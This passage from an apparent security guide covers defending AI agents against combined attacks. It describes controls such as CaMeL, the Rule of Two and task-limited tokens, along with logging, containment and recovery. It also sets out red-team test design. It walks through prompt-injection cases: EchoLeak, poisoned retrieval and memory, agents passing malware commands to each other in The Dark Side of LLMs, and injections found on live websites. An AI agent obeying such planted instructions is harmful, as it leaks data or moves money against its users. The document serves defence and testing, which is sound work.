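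CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool, which can waste the work already done. For example, if a program needs approval before disconnecting a computer from the network but never requests it, CaMeL detects the omission only at the end of a long investigation. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks every path through the program before it starts and shows the planner which path breaks the rule, so that the planner can add the missing step.

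### The Rule of Two

Most companies can't rebuild their agents around an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a design rule that takes much less work. An agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

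A session begins with an empty context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must have human supervision or some other reliable check.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property includes changing things as well as sending data out, so the rule also covers the update agent that deleted firewall logs.

Meta applies the rule to an assistant that reads a user's inbox and answers mail. Its developers could let it read only mail from trusted senders. They could run it somewhere with no private data, which would be safe but of little use for managing an inbox. Or they could let it read everything but send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent's properties can also change during a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its outward connection before opening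 internal files.

A web address can itself carry private data, so to block the outward connection, Meta suggests limiting an agent to addresses that trusted sources returned and forbidding those it builds itself. The list of approved destinations also needs checking, because in EchoLeak, data left through an approved service.

The rule is harder to apply to a combined attack because a stolen account can make a trusted input untrustworthy. The wholesaler's payments assistant has all three properties once an intruder controls a contractor's account, even if the assistant reads only the internal supplier directory and so might seem to have only the last two. Agent memory has a similar effect, since text from an outside email can return in a later session that seems to contain only trusted material. Several agents can also break the rule together even though each satisfies it alone, if one reads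 untrusted mail and passes its contents to another that can make payments.

Meta does not present the rule as complete. The rule does not address excessive privileges, agents' own mistakes or false information in an answer, and a user may confirm a warning without reading it. It works best as a quick way to find the agents that need further protection.

### Authorising each action

Permissions usually define what an account may do in general. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not establish which specific actions someone has authorised. CYFIRMA recommends checking whether the agent may perform the requested action on that object, for the current task and at that moment.

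The translation agency could do that with a task-limited token. When a project manager closes a job, the job system requests a token from the login service that lets the payments agent pay the assigned translator £240, once, within ten minutes. The payment service refuses any call outside those limits. With a standing token, a planted message could instead lead the agent to pay up to the £3,000 cap on fees.

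The limits must come from a source the attacker cannot write to. If the payments agent reads the translator's messages and then requests its own token, planted text can influence the request. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes Progent, a defence in which a model writes the permissions from the user's request alone and software enforces them on every later tool call. Planted text cannot widen those permissions, but the model may still misjudge what the task requires.

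This approach interferes less with ordinary work than CaMeL but gives weaker protection. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks against it succeeded.

*Bounded Agents* shows a useful way to test such controls. It inserted the attacker's tool calls directly into the system, as if an injection had already worked, and checked whether the enforcement software stopped them. The result therefore depended mainly on the control rather than on how susceptible the model was to injection.

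Authorising each action does not help if an intruder can create the task. An intruder with the project manager's stolen login could close a fake job and receive a valid token for it, so the agency still needs the identity checks described earlier.

### Standards for agents' identities and permissions

A company can build these checks itself, but agents often work across products from several suppliers, and those suppliers have to agree on how an agent proves its identity and permissions. CYFIRMA reviewed three such efforts up to late August 2026. They were further along on identity than on permissions.

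The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, hosts a draft on agent authentication. Engineers from Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Zscaler and two identity firms published the first version on 2 March 2026. The draft combines existing standards to give each agent a stable identity it can prove. Outside analysts found the first version's handling of permissions coarse because it considered only what a token allows and did not evaluate individual actions. CYFIRMA could not establish whether the third revision, dated 6 July, had closed that gap. An internet draft is a working document, so companies should not yet treat it as a standard.

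Cross App Access, which the identity company Okta introduced in June 2025, is already in use and is now an official authorisation extension for the Model Context Protocol. An employer's login service decides which other applications each application may reach, and issues short-lived tokens for a stated purpose, so employees don't approve each connection on a consent screen. These tokens replace the kind of broad, lasting grant that the intruders used in the Vercel and Drift thefts.

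The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reportedly published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper's scope includes policy-based access rules, which the IETF draft had not specified. NIST had not produced a finished standard when CYFIRMA wrote.

Adoption is further behind. CYFIRMA cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source tool servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys and only 8.5% used OAuth, the common standard for delegated access. Both the draft and Cross App Access build on OAuth. Companies' internal servers may differ. Before planning around any of these standards, a company should ask its suppliers which ones their products already support.

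### Which control would have stopped which attack

CYFIRMA also judged whether six kinds of control would have interrupted each of its four cases, but nobody tested the controls on a reconstruction of the attacks.

| Control | Vercel | Salesloft Drift | Taiwan | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions limited by task and time | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Central, standards-based agent identity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
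| Tool allowlists, limits on outgoing data, isolation of untrusted text | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| A map of connections between online services | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Detection of misused identities and grants | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Detection of manipulated content | No | No | Partly | Yes |

No row has "yes" in every column. In this assessment, the controls that help against the two token thefts do nothing against EchoLeak, and the two controls that help against EchoLeak do little or nothing against the thefts. A company that spends its whole budget on either group remains exposed to the other kind of attack.

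The "yes" ratings cover different outcomes, though. According to the explanation beside the first rating for Drift, narrower, shorter-lived tokens would probably have limited how much the intruder could export, which is different from preventing the theft. A map of connections would have shown a dangerous grant, but somebody would still have had to remove it. The "no" for permissions against EchoLeak also seems too strict, since narrower access for the employee would have reduced the leak.

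None of the four cases is a combined attack under the definition used here. A combined attack gives the defender more chances to stop it, because its steps depend on each other and blocking any one of them can be enough. In AgentCorruption, for example, either blocking the first agent's access to its own credentials or narrowing its role would have protected the other agents from that attack.

### What human approval can and cannot do

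People can check facts that the other controls cannot. At the wholesaler, a call to the supplier would expose the false account number even if every tag, token and signature were valid. A human check also works against a stolen login, as long as the intruder cannot reach the approver or the source the approver consults.

The main weakness of asking users for permission is fatigue. Willison writes that users who face constant requests may start to approve everything, and that this can happen to careful people too. The security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message in 2025 while tired from jet lag.

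A company can control the number of requests. Suppose the wholesaler makes 40 payments a day and a proper check takes six minutes. Checking every payment would take four hours a day, and the clerk would soon stop calling suppliers. If the software asks only about changed account numbers, and there are three a week, the checks take 18 minutes a week. Rare requests are also easier to take seriously. RTBAS, a defence that *PACE* describes, similarly asks the user only when automatic screening cannot establish that an action is safe.

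The second weakness is that the approver may see a misleading description, because planted text can influence a summary written by the payments assistant. The clerk might read "regular payment to packaging supplier, £18,400" with no mention of the new account. Software should build the approval screen directly from the actual tool call and show the payee, the amount, and the old and new account numbers side by side. The clerk should ignore any explanation in the supplier's record, which the intruder may have planted.

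Human approval helps only when the system requests it. EchoLeak needed no click, so users had no chance to refuse. Meta notes that approval also works poorly for background agents, because stopping to ask a person may be disruptive or ineffective. Those agents need permissions narrow enough that the company can accept the worst they could do unsupervised.

### An order for a team with limited time

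A small team cannot adopt all of these controls at once, so they are listed below starting with those that work against the most kinds of attack for the least effort.

1. Narrow each agent's permissions and revoke grants that nobody uses. This limits the loss whether the attacker arrives through a prompt, a stolen token or a tampered package, and the team can do it with the administration tools it already has. Unit 42 calls a custom role with the fewest necessary permissions the most effective way to limit the damage from a compromised agent. The team can turn on logging and delay new package versions in the same week, since both are mostly changes to settings.

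2. Require independent approval for the few actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying a new account, granting access or publishing software. It comes second because it is the only control here that reliably catches a false account number, and because a short list of actions keeps the number of requests low.

3. Apply the Rule of Two to every agent that reads text from outside. Where an agent has all three properties, try closing the outward connection first, since this often costs the least usefulness. The review takes longer than the first two steps because someone has to decide what each agent can do without, and those steps limit the loss in the meantime.

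4. Move to a current model and turn on the supplier's injection filters. This may take only an hour, and a team can do it earlier if it is convenient. It ranks fourth because it does nothing about stolen tokens or false facts, and a good test score can persuade a team that it has finished.

5. Introduce task-limited tokens for agents that spend money or change access. These require changes to the login service, the agent and the system that receives the request, so the team should start where its suppliers already support Cross App Access or something similar.

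6. Separate planning from untrusted data, as CaMeL does, for any agent that must keep all three properties and run without supervision. This gives the strongest protection against planted instructions, but it needs specialist engineering and policies that someone has to maintain, and the agent will complete fewer tasks. Few small teams will have an agent that justifies the cost.

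## Detecting and containing an attack under way

Combined attacks that get past a company's controls are hard to spot because each team sees only one part, and that part looks normal. At the wholesaler, the staff who manage logins see a contractor sign in with a valid password. The owner of the supplier directory sees the contractor edit a record, which is the contractor's job. The finance team sees the payments assistant prepare a payment for an invoice that did arrive.

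### Joining the records

To see the whole attack, an investigator needs four facts about each thing the agent did:

- who wrote the content the agent read
- which request retrieved that content
- what the agent then did
- which credential it used

These facts are usually recorded in separate logs, so the logs need shared identifiers. In the following invented example from the wholesaler, the intruder has changed the packaging firm's account number.

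| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 2 Nov, 08:41 | Login service | Contractor K signs in from a laptop K has not used before, starting session 71 |
| Mon 2 Nov, 08:52 | Supplier directory | Session 71 changes the packaging firm's account number, creating version 15 of the record |
| Mon 9 Nov, 10:03 | Payments assistant | Request 508, for a new invoice, retrieves version 15 |
| Mon 9 Nov, 10:04 | Payment system | Request 508 prepares £18,400 for the new account, using the assistant's own token |

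The session number links the first two entries, the version number links the second and third, and the request number links the last two. Together, the entries show that someone with no right to make payments, working from an unfamiliar laptop, decided where £18,400 would go.

Joining the logs also reduces false alarms. Suppose contractors sign in 60 times a week and one sign-in in 20 comes from a new device. An alert for every new device would go off three times a week, nearly always because someone had a new laptop. The wholesaler also sees about three changed account numbers a week. An alert that requires both a changed number and a new device would go off by chance about once every seven weeks, so somebody could investigate each one properly. It would still miss an intruder who worked through malware on the contractor's usual laptop, and the wholesaler would then depend on the call to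 the supplier.

The version number is easy to leave out, but without it, an investigator who opens the record in December sees the December text, and by then the intruder may have restored the true account number. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes a similar cleanup by a group that stole secrets through automated GitHub jobs and then quickly reversed its changes, leaving few traces.

The logs should also go to a store that neither the agent nor an ordinary staff account can alter. In AgentCorruption, the default role let an intruder delete session records. The store will contain private text from the documents that agents read, so the company also has to restrict who can read it.

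### Cloudflare's reconstruction of a deleted export

Deleting the main record of an attack may not remove all the evidence. An intruder used a token stolen from Drift to copy Cloudflare's support cases, then deleted the export job, which was the main record of the theft. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the sequence of events from the remaining logs.

| August 2025 (UTC) | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
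| 9 August | Tested a Cloudflare customer's token, which turned out to be invalid |
| 12 August, 22:14 | Signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with Drift's credential and listed the kinds of record it held |
| 13–14 August | Studied how support cases were stored, counted accounts and users, and looked up the limits on requests |
| 16 August | Counted the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 | Signed in from a new network address and started the export |
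| 17 August, 11:15 | Deleted the export job, 24 seconds after the export ended |

Deleting the job left the records of the sign-ins and earlier queries intact. The failed token test on 9 August came from the same network address as the first Salesforce sign-in three days later, so a shared identifier connected these events too.

The export took less than three and a half minutes. Cloudflare recommends monitoring for large exports, but anyone who read such an alert ten minutes later would have been too late to stop this one. The intruder had already spent about four and a half days exploring the system. An alert for queries that a connection had never made before could have given Cloudflare days to react, because a chat product that passes on visitors' details has little reason to count every account or look up request limits. Holding any large export until someone approved it would also have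 worked without a fast human response.

Cloudflare began its response only on 23 August, six days after the data theft, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it.

### Misuse of identity and manipulation of content

Defenders look for misused identities by comparing how someone uses a credential with how its owner normally uses it. They also look for manipulated content by inspecting what an agent reads and checking whether its actions fit the request.

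The Drift theft belongs to the first branch, although CYFIRMA doubts that a single victim could have detected it. In its assessment, each victim's records showed Drift accessing Salesforce as usual, and the anomaly appeared only when someone compared records from many customers. Cloudflare's evidence suggests that a single victim could have noticed it. The account was familiar, but the requests came from addresses at two hosting companies and from programs with names such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". A company that had recorded Drift's usual addresses and programs could have checked for differences, or blocked requests from unknown addresses. Cloudflare concedes that logs of traffic between two outside suppliers can be difficult to capture.

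Identity monitoring misses EchoLeak because the employee signed in normally and Copilot used its normal access. CYFIRMA concludes that only inspecting what the agent retrieves and acts on would detect such an attack. The same applies to an instruction that a stranger emails to the translation agency's intake agent.

Content monitoring misses the Drift and Vercel thefts, which involved no planted text. It also has trouble detecting a false account number, as filters do, and configuration files that start a program without involving a model. Even a person reading the changes might not notice the attack. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) found that ChainDrop changed code repositories under the author name "claude", with a message describing a routine configuration update, which looks ordinary in a company where Claude writes code every day. However, with one type of stolen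 token, the worm could add its files to as many as 50 branches, or parallel versions, of each repository, which an agent fixing one bug would not normally do.

Decoy credentials can help detect both supply-chain compromise and prompt manipulation. Unit 42 recommends leaving fake keys on developers' machines and in build systems and treating any use of them as a serious alert, since nobody has a legitimate reason to try one. A company could also put a fake password in a document that its office assistant can search. If a planted instruction got the assistant to leak the password and the attacker tried it, the login service would send an alert. An attacker who found a real password first might never try the fake one.

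A combined attack often leaves a weak signal in each of its branches, such as a new laptop in one and a changed account number in another. If separate teams monitor the branches, their alerts should all reach one person who can compare them.

### The order of containment

Suppose the wholesaler's joined alert goes off. The usual order of response is as follows.

1. **Stop the agent's actions.** An administrator switches off the agent's tools in the software that runs them and holds any payments or messages still waiting to go out. Typing "stop" into the chat is unreliable, because the model may be following someone else's instructions. The administrator also pauses scheduled tasks and any agents that act on this one's output.

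2. **Preserve evidence.** The team copies the agent's sessions, memory and tool calls, and the exact versions of the documents it retrieved. Deleting the false record first would destroy the best evidence of who wrote it.

3. **Isolate machines.** The team disconnects any computer on which the attacker may have run code, but leaves it switched on, because its working memory may hold evidence that a shutdown would erase.

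4. **Revoke credentials.** From a clean computer, the team cancels the stolen login's sessions, the tokens, and any keys stored in text that the intruder could read. Issuing a new key is not enough if the old one keeps working. Cloudflare disabled Drift's account, revoked its secrets and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions. It then disconnected every outside product from Salesforce and reconnected each one with new secrets.

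5. **Remove poisoned content and memory.** Provenance labels lead from the false record to the summaries and memories drawn from it. If there are no labels, the team can restore a copy from before the intruder's first access and lose some useful notes. In the wholesaler's log, that means a copy from before 2 November, when the intruder signed in. A copy from 8 November, the day before the payment, would bring the false number back.

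6. **Rebuild from known versions.** The team replaces affected machines and software instead of trying to clean them. Unit 42 found a system whose owners had pointed it back to the last clean release of a package. Poisoned copies remained in caches and stored build images, and files that record exact versions still named the infected one. Memory software needs the same check. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, reports that attackers had infected packages of MemOS, an open-source memory framework for agents. A company that restored clean memories into that version would expose its secrets again.

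7. **Check what the agent wrote elsewhere.** The agent may have sent emails, edited tickets, changed permissions or passed text to another agent. Each of these can restart the attack or cause separate harm.

The order of containment steps depends on the attack. In the Drift theft, customers had no infected machine to isolate, and the intruder could keep copying data as long as a token worked. When tokens are stolen from a supplier, the team should revoke them first and can preserve evidence while doing so.

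### The Tensorlake worm and the risk of revoking too soon

Quickly revoking a stolen token can trigger a further attack. On 8 October 2026, an infected version of an npm package for Tensorlake's cloud services came out through the project's own release process. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes a ChainDrop variant with a "hostage token". The malware steals a GitHub token and leaves a monitor on the victim's computer that keeps checking whether the token still works. If the victim revokes it, the monitor runs commands supplied by the attacker.

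Accounts differ on what those commands do. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) states as fact that they delete the user's home folder on Linux and Windows. The Hacker News, drawing on the security firms that analysed the package, says only that the code is designed to "likely trigger a destructive routine". It quotes passages from Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) about stolen credentials, lasting access and remotely supplied code, but none of them mentions deletion.

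Deletion is plausible because an earlier version of the worm reportedly deleted files. Akamai describes a variant that wipes the home folder as soon as someone revokes the token, and VentureBeat reports that the security firm Wiz found the same behavior in the wave of May 2026. For Tensorlake, the evidence supports a trap that runs the attacker's commands, but it doesn't establish whether those commands delete files.

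Analysts also disagree about the August version. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, writes that the worm installs a monitor that checks the token every 60 seconds. Unit 42 found an installer for the monitor in its sample, but nothing in the program ever started it. The two probably examined the same code, since Elastic found identical contents under both file names that the worm used. However, the worm could run new code sent by its operators, so a team could not rule out the monitor by examining the original file alone.

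Marinho points out that the attacker can change the monitor's commands remotely, so nobody can know in advance what revoking the tokens will trigger. The recommended order is therefore to disconnect the machine, copy the evidence, remove the monitor and the worm's other files, and only then revoke the tokens. Disconnecting is safe because the monitor reacts to an error from GitHub, which a disconnected machine cannot receive. Copying the evidence is urgent because the monitor deletes itself after about 24 hours.

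The disconnection has to be complete, because if a company's web filter blocked GitHub by returning an error page, the monitor might interpret that as a revoked token.

Advice published for the August worm did not always account for this danger. Elastic tells victims to revoke their GitHub tokens and does not mention the monitor. Unit 42 tells them to search for the monitor, but lists that step after revocation. A team that followed either list in order could set off the monitor.

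Waiting to revoke the token is also risky, because the attacker already has a copy and can use it from anywhere. Isolating the victim's laptop therefore does not stop a malicious release, and the delay should last only minutes. If the company cannot reach the laptop, it has to weigh the possible loss of the files on it against the harm the attacker could do with the token. If the laptop has a recent backup and the token can publish to thousands of customers, the company should revoke the token at once.

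If the attacker's code may have run on one of the company's machines, the team should isolate that machine before revoking the stolen token. If the attacker took the token from a supplier, the team should revoke it first.

### Why credentials and memory need cleaning together

Changing passwords does not end an attack if an agent's memory is still poisoned. As with the wholesaler's brochure, the planted text could lead the agent to give away the new credentials.

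Cleaning the memory does not end the attack if the attacker still has a token that can write to it, because they can plant the entry again.

The agent therefore has to stay off until the team has both replaced the stolen credentials and cleaned the poisoned memory. If it runs when only the credentials have been replaced, it may give away the new ones. If it runs when only the memory has been cleaned, the attacker may use the old credentials to poison the memory again.

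The remaining credential may belong to a system nobody thought to check. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers stole GitHub tokens using a leaked master key for LiteLLM, software that connects applications to different AI models. Nobody had revoked the key, and the theft was followed by a malicious package release.

### Tests for declaring recovery complete

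The company should turn the agent back on only when it passes tests that someone other than the repair team can repeat.

| Test | The system passes when |
|---|---|
| Try every old credential | Every attempt fails, even after the longest-lived access token should have expired |
| Search stored text by writer and date | Someone has checked or removed everything the stolen account wrote, and every summary or memory drawn from it |
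| Repeat the original request with the agent's tools disconnected from real systems | The retrieval log contains none of the intruder's text |
| Inspect the rebuilt software | Its hashes match the approved versions, no cache contains the infected one, and opening a project starts no unexpected program |
| Match the agent's actions during the attack to requests | An authorised person confirms each request, and the team has reversed or accepted every other action |
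| Run the detection rules on the saved logs | They raise an alert for the original attack |

Cline didn't know it had failed the first test because it checked a management page instead of trying the old token. After a worm like Tensorlake's, the team should clean or rebuild every infected machine before running this test.

When the request is repeated, the retrieval log matters more than the agent's behaviour. If the model follows a planted note 30% of the time, there is a 17% chance that the agent will behave correctly in all five of five independent trials with the note still in place. The log shows in one trial whether the agent read the note. But the trial tests only one question, and a different question might retrieve another poisoned text, so the search by writer and date is still necessary.

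The review should cover the period from the intruder's first access until the last stolen credential stopped working. If the team starts at the first visible harm, it will miss earlier changes. At Cloudflare, that would have left out the sign-in on 12 August and all the queries before the export.

An attacker can still hold stolen data after the system passes every test. Cloudflare notified affected customers on 2 September 2025 because their passwords and keys might have been in the stolen support cases. CYFIRMA reports that other companies kept confirming losses from the Drift theft for months, and that someone reportedly used some of the data in a later extortion attempt. Companies should keep alerts on revoked credentials long after the agent returns to service, since an attempt to use one may be the first sign that someone else has obtained the stolen data.

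## Testing whole attack paths and estimating the risk

A company can test whether its controls and alerts work before an attack happens. With permission, testers can choose an attack path from the map of authority, try it on a copy of the system, and see where it stops.

A model's published test scores cannot replace testing the whole attack path, because they usually cover only one step. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) notes that AgentDojo and three similar benchmarks plant instructions in a single piece of content and check whether the agent carries them out. A company also needs to know whether an attacker could have put the content there, and whether a person or a server would have stopped the action.

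### Setting up a test

The translation agency could test the attack path from a project manager's stolen login through the tickets, the scheduling agent and the payments agent. If a person now has to approve each payment, the path has one more step.

1. **Get written permission.** The agency's director signs a document that names the systems, the accounts, the dates and a person who can stop the test. Cloud providers and tool suppliers may have their own rules, so the testers check those before touching an outside service.
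2. **Build a copy.** It has the same model version, permissions and search settings as the real system. It also has about as many tickets, because a planted ticket must compete with the others to be retrieved. A stand-in for the payment system records requests without moving money. Before the first trial, the testers confirm that the copy cannot reach real mail or payments.
3. **Assume that the theft has happened.** The testers receive an account with a project manager's rights. The test therefore measures what a thief could do with the login, not how likely the theft is.
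4. **Plant a harmless marker.** The testers edit a ticket so that it claims a fee of £41.17 for an invented translator. Neither the name nor the amount appears anywhere else, so a search of the logs shows how far the false claim travelled.
5. **Run an ordinary request.** The testers record the last link that the marker passed and what stopped it. They also run the request without the marker to check that the agents can do their normal work.
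6. **Reset the copy.** This includes the agents' memory, because text left over from one trial could change the next.

Why a trial stopped matters as much as where it stopped. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by having them summarize 100 web pages that contained real injections. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, but in only 0.2% when they received the server's full response. However, 25.8% of the full-response runs ended in an error because the pages were too long for some models, so a tester who counted those errors as resistance would overestimate the system's security.

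In six runs, a model flagged the injection but still carried out the injected instructions. A warning in an agent's reply therefore doesn't prove that the attack failed.

### Measuring each link, the whole path and the time to detection

Suppose the agency runs 20 trials with these invented results.

| Link | Trials that reached it | Trials that passed it | Success rate for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
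| The test account edits the ticket | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| The scheduling agent retrieves the ticket | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| The scheduling agent requests the false fee | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| The payments agent prepares the payment | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| The approver lets the payment through | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The success rate for a link counts only the trials that reached it, so it is a conditional probability, like those the wholesaler multiplied. The success rate for the whole path is 0 out of 20. The table also shows that three of the 20 trials reached the approver, so the agency depends heavily on that one person.

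Time to detection runs from the first use of the stolen account to the first alert that a person reads. The agency should compare it with the time the attack needs. If the three successful runs to the approver took about 40 minutes each, an alert after two hours would have been too late. If someone read an alert in 12 of the 20 trials, but within 40 minutes in only seven, the useful figure is 7 out of 20. An average detection time over the 12 trials would leave out the eight that nobody noticed.

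### What zero successes in 20 trials can prove

A path that never succeeded in the test may still be open. If each trial succeeds with chance p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper bound, here 15%. At a 14% success rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the bound below 1%, the agency would need 299 trials without a success.

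The evidence about the approver is much weaker because only three trials reached them. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 63% on the chance that the approver misses a false payment. The testers can get better evidence by sending the approver 20 false payments directly, as if the earlier links had already failed. They should mix these with ordinary payments and not say which are false, since people check more carefully when they know what to look for. If the approver catches all 20, the upper bound falls to 14%.

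These bounds assume that the trials are independent and that a real attacker would do what the testers did. Testing twenty copies of one ticket gives little information about a different ticket, so the testers should vary the text and let later attempts build on earlier failures. A new model, tool or permission can also change the result, so the agency should repeat the test after any such change.

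### *The Dark Side of LLMs*: one attack by three routes

Testers can send the same attack through several connections to learn which is weakest. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) did this with 18 models available in July 2025, each time trying to get an agent to install malware on the machine where it ran.

| Route | How the command arrived | Vulnerable models |
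|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | In the user's own message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Poisoned retrieval | In hidden text inside a document that the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Trust between agents | From another agent that had read the poisoned document | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Three models resisted poisoned retrieval, and one of them, Llama 4, also resisted direct injection. All three ran the malware when another agent passed on the command. Whenever the malware ran in either of the two attacks that used a poisoned document, the user still received a correct answer, so nothing in the reply revealed the attack.

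The percentages are easy to misread because they count models rather than attempts. The researchers used six prompts, ran each up to three times, and called a model vulnerable if it ran the malware even once. A model that ran the malware in only 15% of attempts would have about a 95% chance of being called vulnerable after 18 runs. Figures for single prompts are more informative. The most effective prompt for poisoned retrieval succeeded against 78% of the models, and a different prompt, passed on by another agent, succeeded against all of them.

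Lupinacci and colleagues also made retrieval easy by keeping the whole planted instruction in one passage, and they did not measure how often the search returned it. The 83.3% figure therefore applies only after retrieval succeeds. In the test of trust between agents, the second agent's only job was to carry out instructions from the first, so it complied partly because of how the system was designed. A payments agent with its own rules about what to accept might behave differently.

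Another experiment shows that an attack's success can depend on which tool the model has. The researchers gave three of the models a tool intended only for checking network connections. Direct injection and poisoned retrieval still worked, because the models added the attacker's command to the tool's input. The attack through a second agent failed, because that agent passed the tool only the network address it needed. When the researchers replaced the tool with one that had a built-in option to run other programs, the attack through a second agent worked on all three models.

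Newer models have superseded all 18, so the percentages do not describe current systems. More recent work suggests that the problem remains. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents often treat each other's messages as trusted analysis or approvals. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes a trade-off in which more trust between agents improves their work but also exposes more data and authority. Neither paper is a replication, and the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues used a different attack and measure. A company that uses several agents can copy the three-route design to get figures for its own system.

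### What counts of incidents show

Tests measure what an attacker could do, and analysts estimate how often attackers do it by counting incidents. In the best-known count, Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded how many of the seven promptware stages each one covered.

| Period | Cases | Cases with four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
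| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 22 |

The abstract gives the total as at least 21, while the introduction gives it as at least 15. The lower number matches the last period alone, and the paper's table of stages adds up to 22. The difference does not change the trend, but anyone quoting the paper should say which figure they use. No case covered more than five stages.

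Most of the entries are demonstrations by researchers, so the trend towards longer chains partly reflects what they chose to build and publish. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to release $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. Brodt and colleagues call this the first case with a real financial impact, and it had only three stages.

The number of stages also does not show whether an attack was a combined attack. EchoLeak covers four stages but does not meet the definition, while the Devin demonstration meets it with only three.

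### Injection found on live websites

Reports from 2026 confirm that people plant instructions for AI systems on real websites. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web. They confirmed 12,075 such injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Targeted searches of two other sources raised the total to 15,387.

Most of these injections were not criminal. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections in the archive on their own sites. Across all the sources, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect content from AI systems, about 3,000 to identify bots, and about 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. Small models reading plain text followed the injections most often, at a rate of 8%. The researchers call injection on web pages "not yet a dominant threat", though they searched for known phrases and would have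 missed unfamiliar ones.

Large companies also use prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and operating instructions as an anti-abuse measure. The company says it will stop.

Google looked for malicious cases in the same public archive and found 32% more in February 2026 than in November 2025. Few of the injections aimed to steal data, and those were simple. Google concluded that attackers were not yet using the more advanced published research at scale, but expected attempts to become more frequent and more sophisticated.

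Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by the security firm Zscaler. The attackers raised their sites' search rankings so that AI agents would find them, then hid instructions in the pages. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* says that attackers are "actively" weaponising prompt injection, and describes a scam page with hidden text meant to get an AI reviewer to approve its advertisement. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed reviewer, and a planted instruction shows only that someone attempted one.

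The security firm Check Point reports the steepest rise. In its *AI Security Report 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026), detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Long prompts are more typical of attacks hidden in documents and web pages. The report's text puts the May figure at nearly 1% of everything observed, but its chart plots separate median rates for short and long prompts, so the 1% may apply only to the long ones. The chart also does not show how many prompts each rate is based on. Wider use of agents or a change in the detector could account for part of the increase.

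Check Point also cites the study by Khodayari and colleagues as evidence that these attacks have moved into "routine use". Planting instructions has become routine, but the study did not find that the instructions routinely work.

### The dispute over how common combined attacks are

Some analysts consider multi-step attacks through AI systems an established pattern. Brodt and colleagues point to the growing number of long attack chains and the range of products affected. Researchers have also shown that the steps can be combined, as in AgentCorruption, and SANDWORM_MODE used such a combination in a real attack. On this view, a company that waits for a large public loss will start defending itself too late.

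Sceptics reply that most confirmed losses needed only stolen credentials or malicious packages. The Drift theft, for example, involved no injected instruction. Criminals can also buy tools for this kind of theft. Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) reports an FBI warning about Kali365, a phishing kit that captures access and refresh tokens from Microsoft 365 users and gives attackers lasting access to their mail and files despite multi-factor authentication.

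Check Point's annual report says conventional attacks on AI infrastructure are among the most actively used. One flaw in Ollama, a program for running models, left roughly 300,000 servers on the internet leaking prompts and keys, and attackers could exploit it without manipulating a model.

The real incidents examined here support the sceptics' view of confirmed losses. SANDWORM_MODE also stole many of the same secrets directly, and nobody has proved that the injected issue title led to the theft of Cline's token. Neither case is therefore a confirmed loss that required manipulating a model. Still, the claim about "most" losses is a judgement from well-known cases, not a count of breaches by cause.

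Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether combined attacks are possible with how often they happen. The demonstrations show that these attacks are possible against real products, while the record of losses is evidence of their frequency. A company can accept the demonstrations without assuming that such attacks are common.

### The missing denominator and reporting bias

An incident rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of companies that attackers could have hit. Twenty successful attacks in a year would mean a 1% risk if 2,000 companies ran vulnerable agents, but 0.001% if two million did. Nobody has a reliable count of either the attacks or the vulnerable companies.

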